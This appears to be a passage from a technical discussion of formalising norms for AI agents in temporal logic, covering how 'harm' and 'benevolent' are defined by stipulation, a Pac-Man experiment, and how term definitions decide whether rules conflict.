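"Do not harm the customer" is easy to write as G[0,20] ¬harm, but people disagree about which events count as harm, and a richer logic cannot resolve that. A refused refund, a leaked address and an upsetting message might each count as harm to some people but not to others.

Systems of norms define words like "unsafe" and "benevolent" by stipulation. Neufeld gives the example "moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe" for a car. In the Pac-Man experiment, the norm was a duty to be "benevolent". Under further rules, eating a person was not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. The resulting behaviour was the same as under a direct ban on eating blue ghosts, so the word "benevolent" added nothing to the stipulations.

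Whether rules are consistent can depend on how the developer defines their terms. If a refused refund counts as harm, "do not harm the customer" conflicts with "refuse refunds without a receipt" whenever a customer without a receipt asks for a refund. If only physical injury counts, the two rules are compatible. If the developer leaves *harm* undefined, the solver can set it to false at every step, and the harm rule will never conflict with a rule about refunds.
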